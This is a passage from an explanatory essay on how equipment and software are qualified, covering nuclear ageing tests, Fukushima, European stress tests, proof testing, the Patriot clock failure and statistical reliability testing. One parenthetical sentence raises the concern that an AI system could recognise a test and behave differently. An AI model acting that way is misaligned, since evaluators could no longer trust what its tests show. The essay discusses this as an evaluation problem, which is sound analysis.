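4. Bolt it to a shaking table as it would be mounted in the plant, and subject it to several moderate earthquakes and then the most severe one in the design basis.
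5. Seal it in a chamber and admit steam, so that temperature and pressure jump within seconds and then follow the predicted course of the accident. Spray it with the chemicals that the plant's own sprays would release.
6. Check throughout that it works for as long as the plant would need it, then measure it again and take it apart.

Testers use the same specimen throughout because damage accumulates. Heat and radiation might harden a rubber seal, shaking might then crack it, and steam might get in through the crack. If each test used a new specimen, all three could pass and the testers would miss this failure.

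The US federal rule *Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants* requires a specimen to be aged, before it is tested, to the condition it would have at the end of its installed life. If that isn't practicable, the laboratory may age it to a shorter life, and the operator must normally replace the installed equipment at the end of that shorter life.

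Earthquake testing isn't always part of the same sequence. The American rule doesn't cover earthquakes. According to the IAEA, most countries assume that an earthquake and a major pipe break won't coincide, so operators may qualify equipment for each separately. Some evidence supports separate qualification, since ageing seems to make little difference to how well most equipment withstands shaking, although lead-acid batteries are an exception.

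A successful type test provides little statistical evidence of reliability. Laboratories often test a single specimen, and a design that fails half the time has an even chance of passing. The IAEA report acknowledges that qualification doesn't require reliability data. Qualification relies instead on margin, making the test harsher than the accident. For example, the peak test temperature might be 8 °C higher than the calculated one. For the most important equipment, ONR suggests starting from a test that lasts 125% of the time the equipment must work in the accident, so a pump that has to run for 10 hours would be tested for 12.5.

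Margin on one specimen is evidence about the others because they are made of the same materials in the same way, and the same materials respond alike to heat and steam. The argument therefore depends on quality control, because if a supplier changes a plastic's formula without telling anyone, the installed equipment is no longer what the laboratory tested. ONR also suggests testing the least favourable combination of dimensions that manufacturing tolerances allow, since a latch that releases freely in one assembly may jam in another.

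### Forty years in three months

The oven in step 2 has to reproduce decades of slow deterioration in a few months. Most laboratories calculate the time with an equation that the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius proposed in 1889. It gives the rate of a chemical reaction at absolute temperature T:

rate = A × exp(−Eₐ / kT)

Here A is a constant, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin) and Eₐ is the activation energy, the barrier that molecules must overcome to react. Dividing the rate in the oven by the rate in the plant gives the acceleration factor:

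F = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_plant − 1/T_oven)]

Suppose a cable has an activation energy of 0.8 eV and spends its life at 50 °C, which is 323 K. The oven is at 120 °C, or 393 K. Then

F = exp[(0.8 / 8.617 × 10⁻⁵) × (1/323.15 − 1/393.15)] ≈ 167

Forty years is 14,610 days, and 14,610 ÷ 167 is about 88 days.

The calculation assumes that the same reaction, with the same activation energy, controls the damage at both temperatures. If it does, heating the cable speeds up the ageing that would happen in the plant. But if a different reaction takes over between 50 °C and 120 °C, the cable ages differently in the oven than it would in the plant.

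Fifield, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Expanded Materials Degradation Assessment (EMDA) Knowledge Gaps*, describe a cable insulation with an activation energy of 135 kJ/mol above 124 °C but only 98 kJ/mol below it. Its true life at 48 °C was 7% of the life extrapolated from the high temperatures, so a predicted 40 years would have been less than three. A second insulation of the same general type had a constant activation energy from 48 °C to 138 °C, so an engineer cannot tell from the material's name alone whether this extrapolation is safe.

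In a very hot oven, the surface of a thick sample can also use up oxygen faster than it diffuses inwards, so the surface hardens while the interior stays almost fresh. In the plant, the slower reaction would reach the whole thickness. Oven ageing can also give unreliable results if it heats a plastic past its melting point. Radiation tests have a similar weakness. Laboratories used to assume that equal doses do equal damage at any dose rate, but experiments showed that this is false for most rubbery materials.

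Even if a single reaction is responsible, the extrapolation depends on knowing its activation energy. Jacobson and Celina (2026), in *Use, limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations for LTO studies*, report that Sweden and Finland use 0.8 eV when the true value is unknown, while IAEA guidance recommends a more cautious 0.65 eV and warns that the value for silicone rubber may be as low as 0.43 eV. The choice has a large effect because the estimated lifetime depends exponentially on the activation energy. If the cable's true value is 0.65 eV, the 88-day test represents about 15 years at 50 °C instead of 40.

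Swedish plants also limit the acceleration factor to 250 unless supporting studies justify more. The 1974 American standard allowed a 100-hour test to represent 40 years, an acceleration factor of about 3,500. Jacobson and Celina consulted specialists in Europe and the Americas and found no agreed method or gold standard.

Other errors make the test underestimate how long a cable will last. Fifield and colleagues cite temperature measurements from an American-designed plant where 54 of 55 monitored locations were cooler than the designers had assumed, by 3 to 28 °C. For a cable at 40 °C instead of the assumed 50 °C, the 88-day test would represent about 100 years of service. But the remaining location was 7 °C hotter than assumed, and for a cable at 57 °C the test would represent only about 22 years.

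These uncertainties are one reason operators keep inspecting equipment after it has qualified. In an older guide, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted that artificial ageing could not simulate every significant kind of degradation, and suggested combining it with surveillance and maintenance of selected equipment in the plant. According to the IAEA, France and Germany treat tests on artificially aged equipment as evidence that worn equipment can survive an accident, but don't use them to predict how many years it will last.

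### Accidents too large to stage

The steam chamber in step 5 follows a temperature and pressure curve from a computer model. Nobody can break the main coolant pipe of a full-size power reactor to measure the real curve.

The models divide the plant into hundreds of connected volumes and calculate how mass, momentum and energy move between them. In *Reliability Analysis of the Concrete Biological Shield in Aging Nuclear Infrastructure*, Alnaggar, Sabatino and colleagues (2025) simulated a loss of coolant in a generic reactor with RELAP5, a widely used program of this kind. The conservation laws in these programs are well established, but the programs also need formulas for things like the friction between steam and water, or the heat that a fuel rod loses as it dries out. These formulas come from experiments on single pipes or small bundles of rods, so someone has to check that together they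 give the right answer for a whole plant.

Scaled integral tests do this with a small working copy of the entire cooling system. Japan's Large Scale Test Facility, for example, has the full height and pressure of a pressurised water reactor but 1/48 of its volume, and it uses electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel. Full pressure keeps the properties of the water and steam the same, and full height preserves the effect of gravity, which drives circulation when the pumps stop. If the designers reduce power by the same factor as volume, each litre of water receives as much heat as in the plant, and events happen at the same speed.

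A test facility can't reproduce every feature of a reactor to scale. At full height and 1/48 of the volume, a typical vessel or pipe is about 1/7 as wide, so each litre of water touches about seven times as much metal. Heat stored in the walls therefore matters much more than it would in a reactor. Engineers account for this by using the program to predict the behaviour of the test facility itself, including its thick walls. If the predictions are correct, they have better reason to trust the program's equations for the real reactor.

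Engineers can also repeat an accident at several sizes. In one series, European and Japanese laboratories tested similar small pipe breaks in facilities with about 1/712, 1/427, 1/100 and 1/48 of a reactor's volume. If a computer program's prediction errors had grown steadily with facility size, nobody should have relied on it for a full-size reactor. In some exercises, analysts must submit their predictions before they see the measurements, which prevents them from adjusting the model to fit.

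The tests find things that the models leave out. From 1978, researchers at the LOFT facility in Idaho staged losses of coolant in a small reactor with a real nuclear core. In the first test, water returned to the core within seconds and cooled the fuel much earlier than calculations had predicted. The error was on the safe side, but specialists argued about whether instruments attached to the fuel rods had helped to cool them. Even with a good match at 1/48 scale, engineers still have to extrapolate to a full-size reactor. That extrapolation is much better founded than a guess, because the physics is the same and the engineers know which effects change with size.

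### Fukushima

A validated model can predict what follows from a given accident, but engineers have to choose which accidents to model. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut all the external power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically. Twelve of the plant's thirteen emergency diesel generators started as intended, and the other was out of service for maintenance.

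About fifty minutes later a tsunami flooded the site. It wrecked the seawater pumps that most of the diesel generators needed for cooling, and filled basements that housed many of the generators and much of the electrical switchgear. Only one generator, an air-cooled diesel at Unit 6, kept supplying power. Two other air-cooled diesels survived, but the flood disabled the switchgear needed to distribute their electricity. The plant therefore lost most of the benefit of cooling its generators in different ways. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted.

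If each of the twelve diesels had an independent 1 in 20 chance of failing, the probability of losing at least eleven would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. A beta factor of 5% raises the chance of losing them all to 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. That figure is much more sensible but still misleading, because it is an average over every kind of demand. For a demand that came with a flood this deep, the chance of losing nearly all of them was close to 1.

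The earthquake and tsunami created the need for emergency power and also destroyed the means of supplying it. ONR tells inspectors to give no credit to a safety system unless someone can show that it is independent of the fault it guards against. By that standard, diesel generators in a basement, however many there are, deserve no credit against a flood that can reach them.

The plant's designers had considered tsunamis, but the design basis was too low. The original licence assumed a height of about 3 metres, and the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised its estimate to about 6 metres. The ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level, and the water reached roughly 14 to 15 metres. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers had assumed a large earthquake off the coast of Fukushima and calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. The company asked for further study of the assumption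 and had built no new defences by 2011. Qualification tests could not have exposed the problem, because the laboratory takes its worst case from the design basis.

### The European stress tests

Two weeks after the accident, European Union leaders called for a safety review of all the Union's nuclear plants. Switzerland and Ukraine joined the reviews, which became known as "stress tests", a term already familiar from banking. Operators reassessed their margins on paper, using existing drawings, calculations and plant inspections, rather than by shaking or flooding equipment. National regulators reviewed the results, and then teams from other countries examined the regulators' reports and visited some of the plants.

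The reviews covered earthquakes, floods and extreme weather, the loss of electrical power and of cooling water, and the management of an accident once fuel begins to melt. For earthquakes and floods, the operator first had to justify the existing design basis, then consider how far beyond it the shaking or water level could go before the plant could no longer prevent fuel damage. Many operators estimated the earthquake margin from the "high confidence of low probability of failure" levels of individual components, looking for the weakest one that the plant couldn't do without.

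For power and cooling, the operators had to assume that successive layers of protection failed, however unlikely that was. If external power and then the backup diesels failed, they had to work out how long the batteries would last and how long after that the fuel would overheat. This avoids multiplying the failure probabilities of individual diesels, which makes the loss of a dozen look impossible.

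The reviewers looked especially for cliff edges, where slightly worse conditions lead to a much worse outcome. A flood that stops one centimetre below a doorsill may do no harm, but it may submerge the switchgear if it rises another two centimetres. A 50% margin on flood height is valuable if the consequences grow gradually, but an operator who knows where the doorsill is can raise the sill.

These were calculations, so their results depended on the accuracy of the drawings and models behind them. An overlooked cable duct, for example, could let water in well below the calculated height. The calculations still exposed practical weaknesses. In October 2012 the European Commission reported that operators at four reactors would have less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all electrical power or their main source of cooling. Plants across Europe later bought mobile generators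 and pumps, and many store them away from the buildings they are meant to serve.

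## Why does stress testing prove less about software than about steel?

Engineers overload a part to learn how it will behave under ordinary loads. Fracture mechanics explains why a tank that survives 125% of its working pressure will usually survive 100%.

### What an overload test rules out

Chell, McClung and colleagues (1994), in *Significant Issues in Proof Testing*, a review for NASA, describe the proof test as an established way to screen out defects in new hardware. The tester applies a load greater than any the part will meet in service. Because the critical crack depth falls with the square of the stress,

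deepest crack that survives the test ÷ critical crack in service = (service stress ÷ test stress)²

When a part passes a test at 125% of its service load, any remaining crack is at most 1/1.25² = 0.64 times the depth that would break the part in service. If that depth is 10 mm, the part has no crack deeper than 6.4 mm right after the test. Engineers know roughly how fast cracks grow under repeated loads, so they can calculate how long a 6.4 mm crack would take to reach 10 mm and repeat the test before then.

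Tougher steel can pass the test with a deeper crack in it, so the cautious assumption here is high toughness, whereas in most fracture calculations it is low toughness. A damage tolerance handbook from AFGROW quotes American military guidance that requires an upper-bound toughness value for this reason. If the steel is 20% tougher than the engineer assumed, a crack 9.2 mm deep could survive the test. The handbook also describes testing the part cold, when it is more brittle and smaller cracks will break it.

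A proof test can mislead in other ways. Chell and colleagues discuss damage from the test itself, material that degrades afterwards, and service loads that a test can't reproduce. These are physical effects that an engineer can study and allow for.

### Inputs have no order of severity

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), the computer scientist David Parnas argued that a system described by continuous functions can contain "no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs cause small changes in its outputs. A typical program can't be described by continuous functions.

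Parnas slightly overstates how smoothly the physical world behaves. A brittle crack spreads suddenly, and floodwater does no harm until it reaches the top of the doorsill. But a proof test works without smoothness as long as a higher load is at least as severe as a lower one and a known mechanism connects the two.

Programs offer neither. Suppose a reactor should trip when the pressure reaches 160 bar, and the program converts sensor voltages to pressures with a table in which one entry is wrong, so that it reads 161 bar as 16.1. The program will trip the reactor at 160.5 bar and at 170 bar, but not at 161. A tester who sees it pass the "harder" test at 170 bar learns nothing about 161. Intel's Pentium processor had a fault of this kind in 1994. It got certain divisions wrong because entries were missing from a lookup table.

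Changing a single bit can make a large difference to what a program does. In the usual 16-bit format for signed numbers, changing the first bit turns 1 into −32,767. If the next instruction depends on whether the value is negative, the program takes a different path from there on.

If testers can't reason from one input to the next, they might try every input. This is practical for a function with one 32-bit input, which has only about 4.3 billion cases. Two such inputs give 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cases, which would take about 585 years at a billion tests a second. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) calculated that testing a circuit on every pair of 27-bit numbers it could multiply would take over 10,000 years. At a billion tests a second, this would take about seven months. But each further 32-bit input multiplies the work by 4.3 billion, and most programs also store data between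 inputs. Ruthruff, Armstrong and colleagues (2012) point out in *Leveraging Formal Methods and Fuzzing to Verify Security and Reliability Properties* that a system with only 300 two-valued state variables has more possible states than there are protons in the universe.

Computer hardware has many states too, but Parnas notes that manufacturers build much of it from copies of small circuits, which they can test exhaustively. Software seldom has such repetition.

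Some programs do behave smoothly. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) shows that sorting is continuous. Changing each number in a list by at most 1 changes each number in the sorted list by at most 1, even though the program may take different branches. The length of the shortest route through a network is also continuous, although the route itself can change abruptly. The paper's method proves that a program is continuous by checking that its branches give matching results at the point where it switches between them.

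Random tests are more informative about a continuous program, because it has no isolated inputs at which the output suddenly jumps. But someone must first show that the program is continuous. A correct sorting program is continuous, but the tester is looking for faulty ones, which may not be. Chaudhuri and colleagues also accept that complete software systems are rarely continuous.

### "Always" and "never"

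Sandia National Laboratories engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, which contain more and more digital logic. A weapon must always work when properly authorised and never otherwise. *Formal Methods*, a 2023 Sandia report by Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues, treats testing and simulation as sufficient for physical behaviour such as aerodynamics and heat transfer, but argues that "always/never" requirements on digital logic need mathematical reasoning as well. One failed test shows that a requirement isn't met, but passing tests can't prove that it is, because each test follows a single path through the program.

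The claim about physics is slightly overstated, because the cable insulation aged by a different reaction below 124 °C. But engineers found that problem by adding a few ovens at lower temperatures, whereas a few more tests of a program may bring them no closer to finding its fault.

Ruthruff and colleagues, also at Sandia, compared random testing with a model checker, a tool that works through every reachable state of a model. In one example, two alarm sensors shared a counter. To record an intrusion, a sensor reads the counter, adds one and writes the result back. Ten intrusions at each sensor should give a count of 20, but the sensors can interfere with each other:

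1. Sensor A reads 0 and pauses.
2. Sensor B records nine intrusions, so the counter stands at 9.
3. A finishes its first update and writes 1 over the 9.
4. B reads that 1 for its tenth intrusion and pauses.
5. A records its remaining nine, so the counter stands at 10.
6. B finishes and writes 2.

In 10 million random simulations, which took about an hour, the lowest count was 9. The model checker took only a few minutes to find a sequence that led to a count of 2. Random testing exposed the fault, since any count below 20 is wrong, but it greatly understated the consequences.

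Another example used circuits that should accept only one 32-bit code, like a combination lock, but some also accepted wrong codes. The researchers tried 1,000 random inputs on each flawed circuit and never found the flaw, whereas the model checker found it every time. This was a weak test, because 1,000 inputs cover only about one in four million of the possible codes. At a million inputs a second, a tester could try every 32-bit code in 72 minutes, but trying every 64-bit code would take about 585,000 years.

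### Logic that tolerates disturbance

Some of the same researchers have tried to make digital logic more like a well-behaved physical system. In *Digital System Robustness via Design Constraints* (2015), Mayo, Armstrong and Hulette generated random networks of 20 logic elements, each of which holds a 0 or a 1 and updates it using the values of the elements connected to it. They kept the networks that could add two one-bit numbers correctly, then introduced errors in 1% of the bits. The errors tended to die out when the elements averaged fewer than two inputs each, and to spread when they averaged more than two.

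A model checker confirmed the difference for two of the networks. In the chaotic one, a single error at any of 20 time steps could corrupt the answer. In the quiet one, only an error in the last five steps could do so, because the network had time to recover from earlier ones.

*Robust Digital Computation in the Physical World* (Mayo, 2017) suggests that programming languages with this kind of "smoothness" built in could let testers generalise more confidently to inputs they haven't tried. The idea also applies to accidents, where fire or radiation can make a chip behave in ways its designers never intended. *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls* (Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues) describes simulating the electrical damage to a circuit, then adding the resulting bit errors to a logical model to check whether the safety requirements still hold.

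So far the evidence comes from a very small adder and concerns disturbances, which are closer to random failures than to systematic ones. If the designer has given a quiet network the wrong rule, it will reliably settle on the wrong answer. A protection system also can't be smooth everywhere, because at some pressure it has to switch from not tripping the reactor to tripping it.

Sandia National Laboratories' current research programme, Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems, has $45 million over seven years and covers nuclear weapons, hypersonic vehicles, satellites and critical infrastructure such as nuclear power generators. Sandia's *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (2024) attributes the difficulty of assuring such systems to "rampant discontinuity" across a vast number of states, and describes today's methods as ad hoc, slow,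 costly and rarely able to handle more complex designs.

The programme plans to measure its progress through three exercises on small controllers, including a satellite component. In the first, researchers have two weeks to reassess a controller after a surprise such as a failed test. In the second, they have six months to build a new controller to altered requirements. In the third, they try to produce a completely assured controller at any cost, though the programme's leaders assume this is impossible. One research goal is to make analysis at least a hundred times cheaper or faster, or able to handle designs a hundred times more complex. These plans suggest that digital assurance is far from routine engineering, even for simple devices.

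### What software stress tests find

Testers have several ways to stress software. All of them depend on an oracle, a means of deciding whether an output is correct.

| Method | What the tester does | Faults it tends to find | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load test | Sends work faster than the system should ever receive it | Missed deadlines, full queues, tasks that block each other | The system copes with this mix of work up to this rate |
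| Endurance test | Runs the system for much longer than usual | Memory leaks, accumulating errors, counters that overflow | The system lasts this long in these conditions |
| Boundary values | Tries inputs at each limit and just either side of it | Wrong comparisons, overflow | The program handles these particular limits correctly |
| Fuzzing | Generates large numbers of unusual inputs automatically | Crashes, endless loops, corrupted memory | These inputs caused no failure that the oracle could recognise |
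| Fault injection | Flips bits, disconnects sensors, garbles messages | Mistakes in the code that handles errors | The system tolerates these disturbances at these moments |

Load testing is the closest software equivalent of a proof test. Delays usually grow with the amount of work, so a system that keeps up with 2,000 messages a second will probably keep up with 1,000. But some timing faults appear only when two tasks coincide, and a heavier load may make that less likely.

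Passing an endurance test may not show that software will keep working even slightly longer than the test lasted. For example, a 32-bit counter of milliseconds returns to zero after 49.7 days, so a program that mishandles the reset can run without error for 49 days and fail on day 50.

Boundary testing depends on knowing where the boundaries are. The specification gives some of them, such as a trip at 160 bar, but others come from how a programmer chose to store a number. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 40 seconds into its flight after its software tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. A tester who knew about the 16-bit limit could have tried a number too large for it.

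Fuzzing can reach cases that nobody thought of. A crash is easy to recognise without knowing the right answer, but a plausible wrong answer is much harder to spot. Purely random inputs seldom get past a check for one exact 32-bit value, so many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and vary it. Ruthruff and colleagues suggest using proofs to narrow the search. If a proof fixes 10 bits of a 64-bit input, the fuzzer has about a thousand times fewer cases to cover.

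Fuzzing has a good record on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Mayo and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which randomly generated tests found hundreds of errors in mainstream C compilers. The same tests found none in the core of CompCert, which its developers had mathematically proved correct. CompCert's result is impressive mainly because the errors found in other compilers give some idea of what the tests can detect.

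Fault injection can show that a controller survives the loss of a sensor, but it is unlikely to reveal that the controller's normal calculation is wrong.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 Americans. A Patriot missile battery there had failed to track it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, traced the failure to an error in how the battery calculated time.

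Once the Patriot's radar has detected a Scud, the computer calculates where the missile should appear next and processes only that part of the radar beam. The system clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal one. The computer's 24-bit version was too small by a fraction of 2⁻²⁰, or about one part in a million. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, which is 360,000 seconds, so the error was about

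360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds

This timing error should still have been harmless. Tracking depends on the interval between two radar pulses, and if both times are slow by one part in a million, so is the interval. Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that when programmers adapted the old software for fast missiles, they added a more accurate routine for converting the time, but didn't insert it everywhere it was needed. This partial correction made the program less accurate, because it now subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one and the errors no longer cancelled.

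GAO lists the effect at different running times:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the Scud would be outside the search area. An endurance test could have exposed this if the testers had run the system for a day or more and then presented a simulated Scud. Without a target, the computer would have seemed to be running normally. With an aircraft at twice the speed of sound, the kind of target the system was designed for, the search area would have shifted less than half as far.

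Nobody had run such a test, because the designers expected a battery to stay in one place for only a few hours. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the search area after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to time, so it would reach 50%, the point at which the system loses its target, after 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials corrected the software but didn't calculate when that would happen, because they assumed other users ran their batteries for shorter periods. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have cleared the error. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army later ran an endurance test.

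A working clock might not have saved the barracks. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

This fault was unusually like a crack for a software fault, because it grew steadily with time and a measurement at eight hours predicted what would happen at twenty. A fault that depends on a rare combination of inputs gives no such warning. In the 1980s the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine was involved in at least six accidents, and Ruthruff and colleagues describe patients receiving about 100 times the intended dose after the operator pressed a particular combination of keys. Running the machine for 100 hours would not reveal the fault unless someone happened to press those keys. Similarly, a tester who repeats the same thousand codes on the flawed 32-bit circuits for a year learns no more than on the first day.

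### Where mathematics gives a margin

Rounding error is one part of software where engineers can calculate a margin much as they do for steel. Most computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. Unless a result is too large or too small for the format, each addition or multiplication changes it by at most a known fraction u, which is 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) in the common 32-bit format. If a program adds n numbers one after another, then to a good approximation

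error in the sum ≤ (n − 1) × u × (sum of the numbers' sizes)

Suppose a program averages 1,000 temperature readings of up to 100 °C. Rounding during the addition can change the sum by at most 999 × (6 × 10⁻⁸) × 100,000 ≈ 6 °C, and therefore the average by at most about 0.006 °C. This bound holds for every set of readings in that range, including those nobody has tested.

A similar calculation would have shown how long the Patriot could run safely. Tracking fails when the clock error reaches about 0.0687 seconds. The error is the running time multiplied by 2⁻²⁰, so the limit is 0.0687 × 2²⁰ ≈ 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours.

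Larger programs have too many operations to analyse by hand. Sandia National Laboratories' *Improving assurance of high-consequence systems using formal methods and automated reasoning* (2025) describes research with the University of Oregon on automatically computing the worst-case rounding error across all possible inputs.

These bounds become much harder to use when a program branches. If a rounded pressure of 159.9999 bar should have been 160.0001, the error is tiny, but the program may take the wrong branch and fail to trip the reactor. An engineer can deal with that particular case by setting the trip point a little lower. The bounds also assume that the program performs the intended calculation. The Patriot software didn't, because the programmers had left the new conversion routine out of some places that needed it.

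## How much reliability can failure-free testing demonstrate?

A tester who can't infer how software will handle one input from how it handled another can still test a random sample of inputs, as an opinion pollster samples people. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), a report for the European Space Agency, defines statistical testing as testing with randomly generated cases that have the same probabilities as in real use. A system's operational profile is the probability distribution of its inputs in use. If nine reactor upsets in ten are turbine trips, about nine tests in ten should simulate turbine trips.

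This is a poor way to find a rare fault, because most of the tests are ordinary cases. But it lets the testers estimate the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which they can't do with stress tests.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a program has a pfd of p. If the tests are independent, it passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want n to be large enough that a program with an unacceptable pfd would probably have failed at least once. For a confidence level C, they set

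(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

and solve for the number of tests:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a pfd of 10⁻⁴, this gives 29,956 tests at 95% confidence and 46,049 at 99%. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so the rule simplifies to about 3/p tests for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%.

| Claimed pfd | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence | Time for the 95% figure at one minute a test |
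|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 300 | 460 | 5 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 2 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 7 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 6 years |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figures for software in continuous use, with hours in place of demands. A claim of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour therefore requires 3 million failure-free hours, or about 340 years on one machine.

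The 95% means that a program with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests. The probability that this particular program is good enough also depends on how good it seemed before the tests, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

To have a good chance of passing, a program must be much more reliable than the claim requires. One with a true pfd of 5 × 10⁻⁵, twice as good as required, would still have about a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests. At 10⁻⁵, the chance would be 26%. One failure in about 47,000 tests also supports 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, but engineers normally correct the fault, which creates a new program and restarts the test count at zero.

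Computers can sometimes run the tests very quickly. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test environment at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 tests of an in-service control algorithm per second on each processor core. At that speed, one core could run the 4.6 million tests needed for a pfd of 10⁻⁶ in four hours. The oracle, an executable version of the specification that checked each answer, took up most of the time. Without it, each core could have run about a million cases a second.

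Ashmore also explains why even a rough figure is useful. Suppose an accident happens if component C fails, with probability 10⁻⁵, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails with probability 10⁻². Analysts sometimes enter an absurdly low probability for the program, such as 10⁻³¹, and then C looks like the only thing worth improving. If the lowest figure they can justify for the program is 10⁻², the program and its backup fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, assuming independence. That is ten times the figure for C, so the money should go to improving the program or its backup first.

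### Four assumptions

The rule holds only if the tests follow the right operational profile. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs in the tests must be identical to the one in use, and they give maintenance modes as an example. Some critical software has a hidden mode for its maintainers, in which it no longer does its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The supplier's operating records don't contain that combination, but if a new user's plant occasionally produces it, the software will fail there, however many failure-free hours the supplier has logged.

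Taken literally, "identical" would rule out almost every application, since nobody knows exactly what a plant will do in the next thirty years. A weaker condition still gives a useful answer. If no kind of demand is more than ten times as common in the plant as in the tests, the pfd in the plant can be at most ten times the pfd in the tests, so 30,000 clean tests support 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁴. The maintenance mode defeats this argument too, because its trigger never appears in the tests at all. (So would a program that could recognise a test and behave differently, which is a real concern with AI systems.)

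A program's surroundings are part of its input. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developers had tried to make sure it didn't depend on GPS signals, and assured assessors that it didn't. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Tests in a laboratory with good GPS reception would have missed this dependence, no matter how many were run.

The second assumption is that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why they might not be. Inputs that cause failures tend to lie close together, so a system that drifts into such a region may fail repeatedly. One failure can also corrupt the program's memory and cause the next. If tests came in batches of 100 that always passed or failed together, 30,000 tests would provide only as much evidence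 as 300 independent ones.

Testers can restart the program before every test to clear its memory. But if the plant runs it for months without a restart, the tests don't match how the plant uses it. The Patriot battery's clock error would never have shown up in tests that each began with a restart.

The rule also requires an oracle that recognises every failure. If the oracle misses nine failures in ten, testers see failures at a tenth of the true rate, and 30,000 tests with no observed failures support a claim of only 10⁻³.

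Finally, the software must stay the same. It may behave differently in a new version, with a different setting or on a different processor, and the rule makes no exception for small changes.

### EDF's tests on plant devices

EDF Energy, which operates Britain's nuclear power stations, uses statistical testing on bought-in devices that contain software. Kuball (2024) describes several cases in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, including one on relays that protect the motors of gas circulators, the machines that drive coolant gas through a reactor. The relays must respond to electrical faults such as excess current, earth faults and overheating.

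The engineers built an operational profile from four situations, including start-up and normal operation, and gave the relevant protection functions equal weight in each, which suggests that they relied more on judgement than on records of how often each fault occurs. They combined statistical tests with checks on particular scenarios and demonstrated a pfd below 10⁻² with high confidence. The work cost about £50,000 to £70,000. Specifying the tests took three to six months, and running and analysing them took about six more, although the pandemic stretched the project to about two years. The relays then worked in the plant for more than two years without trouble.

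Under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating a failure probability of 10⁻² takes only a few hundred failure-free tests, so machine time was unlikely to be the main expense. Someone also has to work out what the plant does, build equipment to simulate it, and decide the right response in every case.

A second project tested a replacement controller for a valve that releases steam pressure. The engineers simulated the plant on a computer and varied the starting pressure, the volume of steam and the speed of the pressure changes. To judge whether the new controller behaved correctly, they compared it with a model of it and with the obsolete controller. The tests exposed a configuration error, which arose because the engineers lacked information about the device's internal control method. After they corrected it, the controller passed every test.

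The largest test counts come from an alarm chain of two devices in sequence. A detector detects a change in strain of more than 60 units over 7 seconds, and a second device, the annunciator, raises the alarm. EDF could not run large numbers of tests on the whole chain, so the engineers tested each device separately, with about 3,000 tests on the annunciator and more than 3,000 on the detector. About a tenth of the detector tests included a broken wire or a power interruption.

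At first the detector missed some changes only slightly above the limit. The device rounded its time setting down to the nearest 5 seconds, which the manufacturer had not documented. A strain that rises by 60 units in 7 seconds rises by only about 43 in 5, so the detector could miss it. The engineers changed the configuration to allow for this and ran a new set of tests without a failure. The annunciator took longer than expected to respond and to restart after losing power, and EDF added these delays to the operating instructions.

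Under the zero-failure rule, 3,000 failure-free tests support a pfd of at most about 10⁻³ for each device at 95% confidence. The chain fails if either device fails, so its pfd would be at most about 2 × 10⁻³, well below the 10⁻² EDF needed. The confidence that both device limits hold is at least 90%, because each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

In both projects, the tests found mistakes in how the engineers had set up the device. A study of the manufacturer's code alone would probably have missed them, since the code may have been doing what the manufacturer intended.

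### A billion hours

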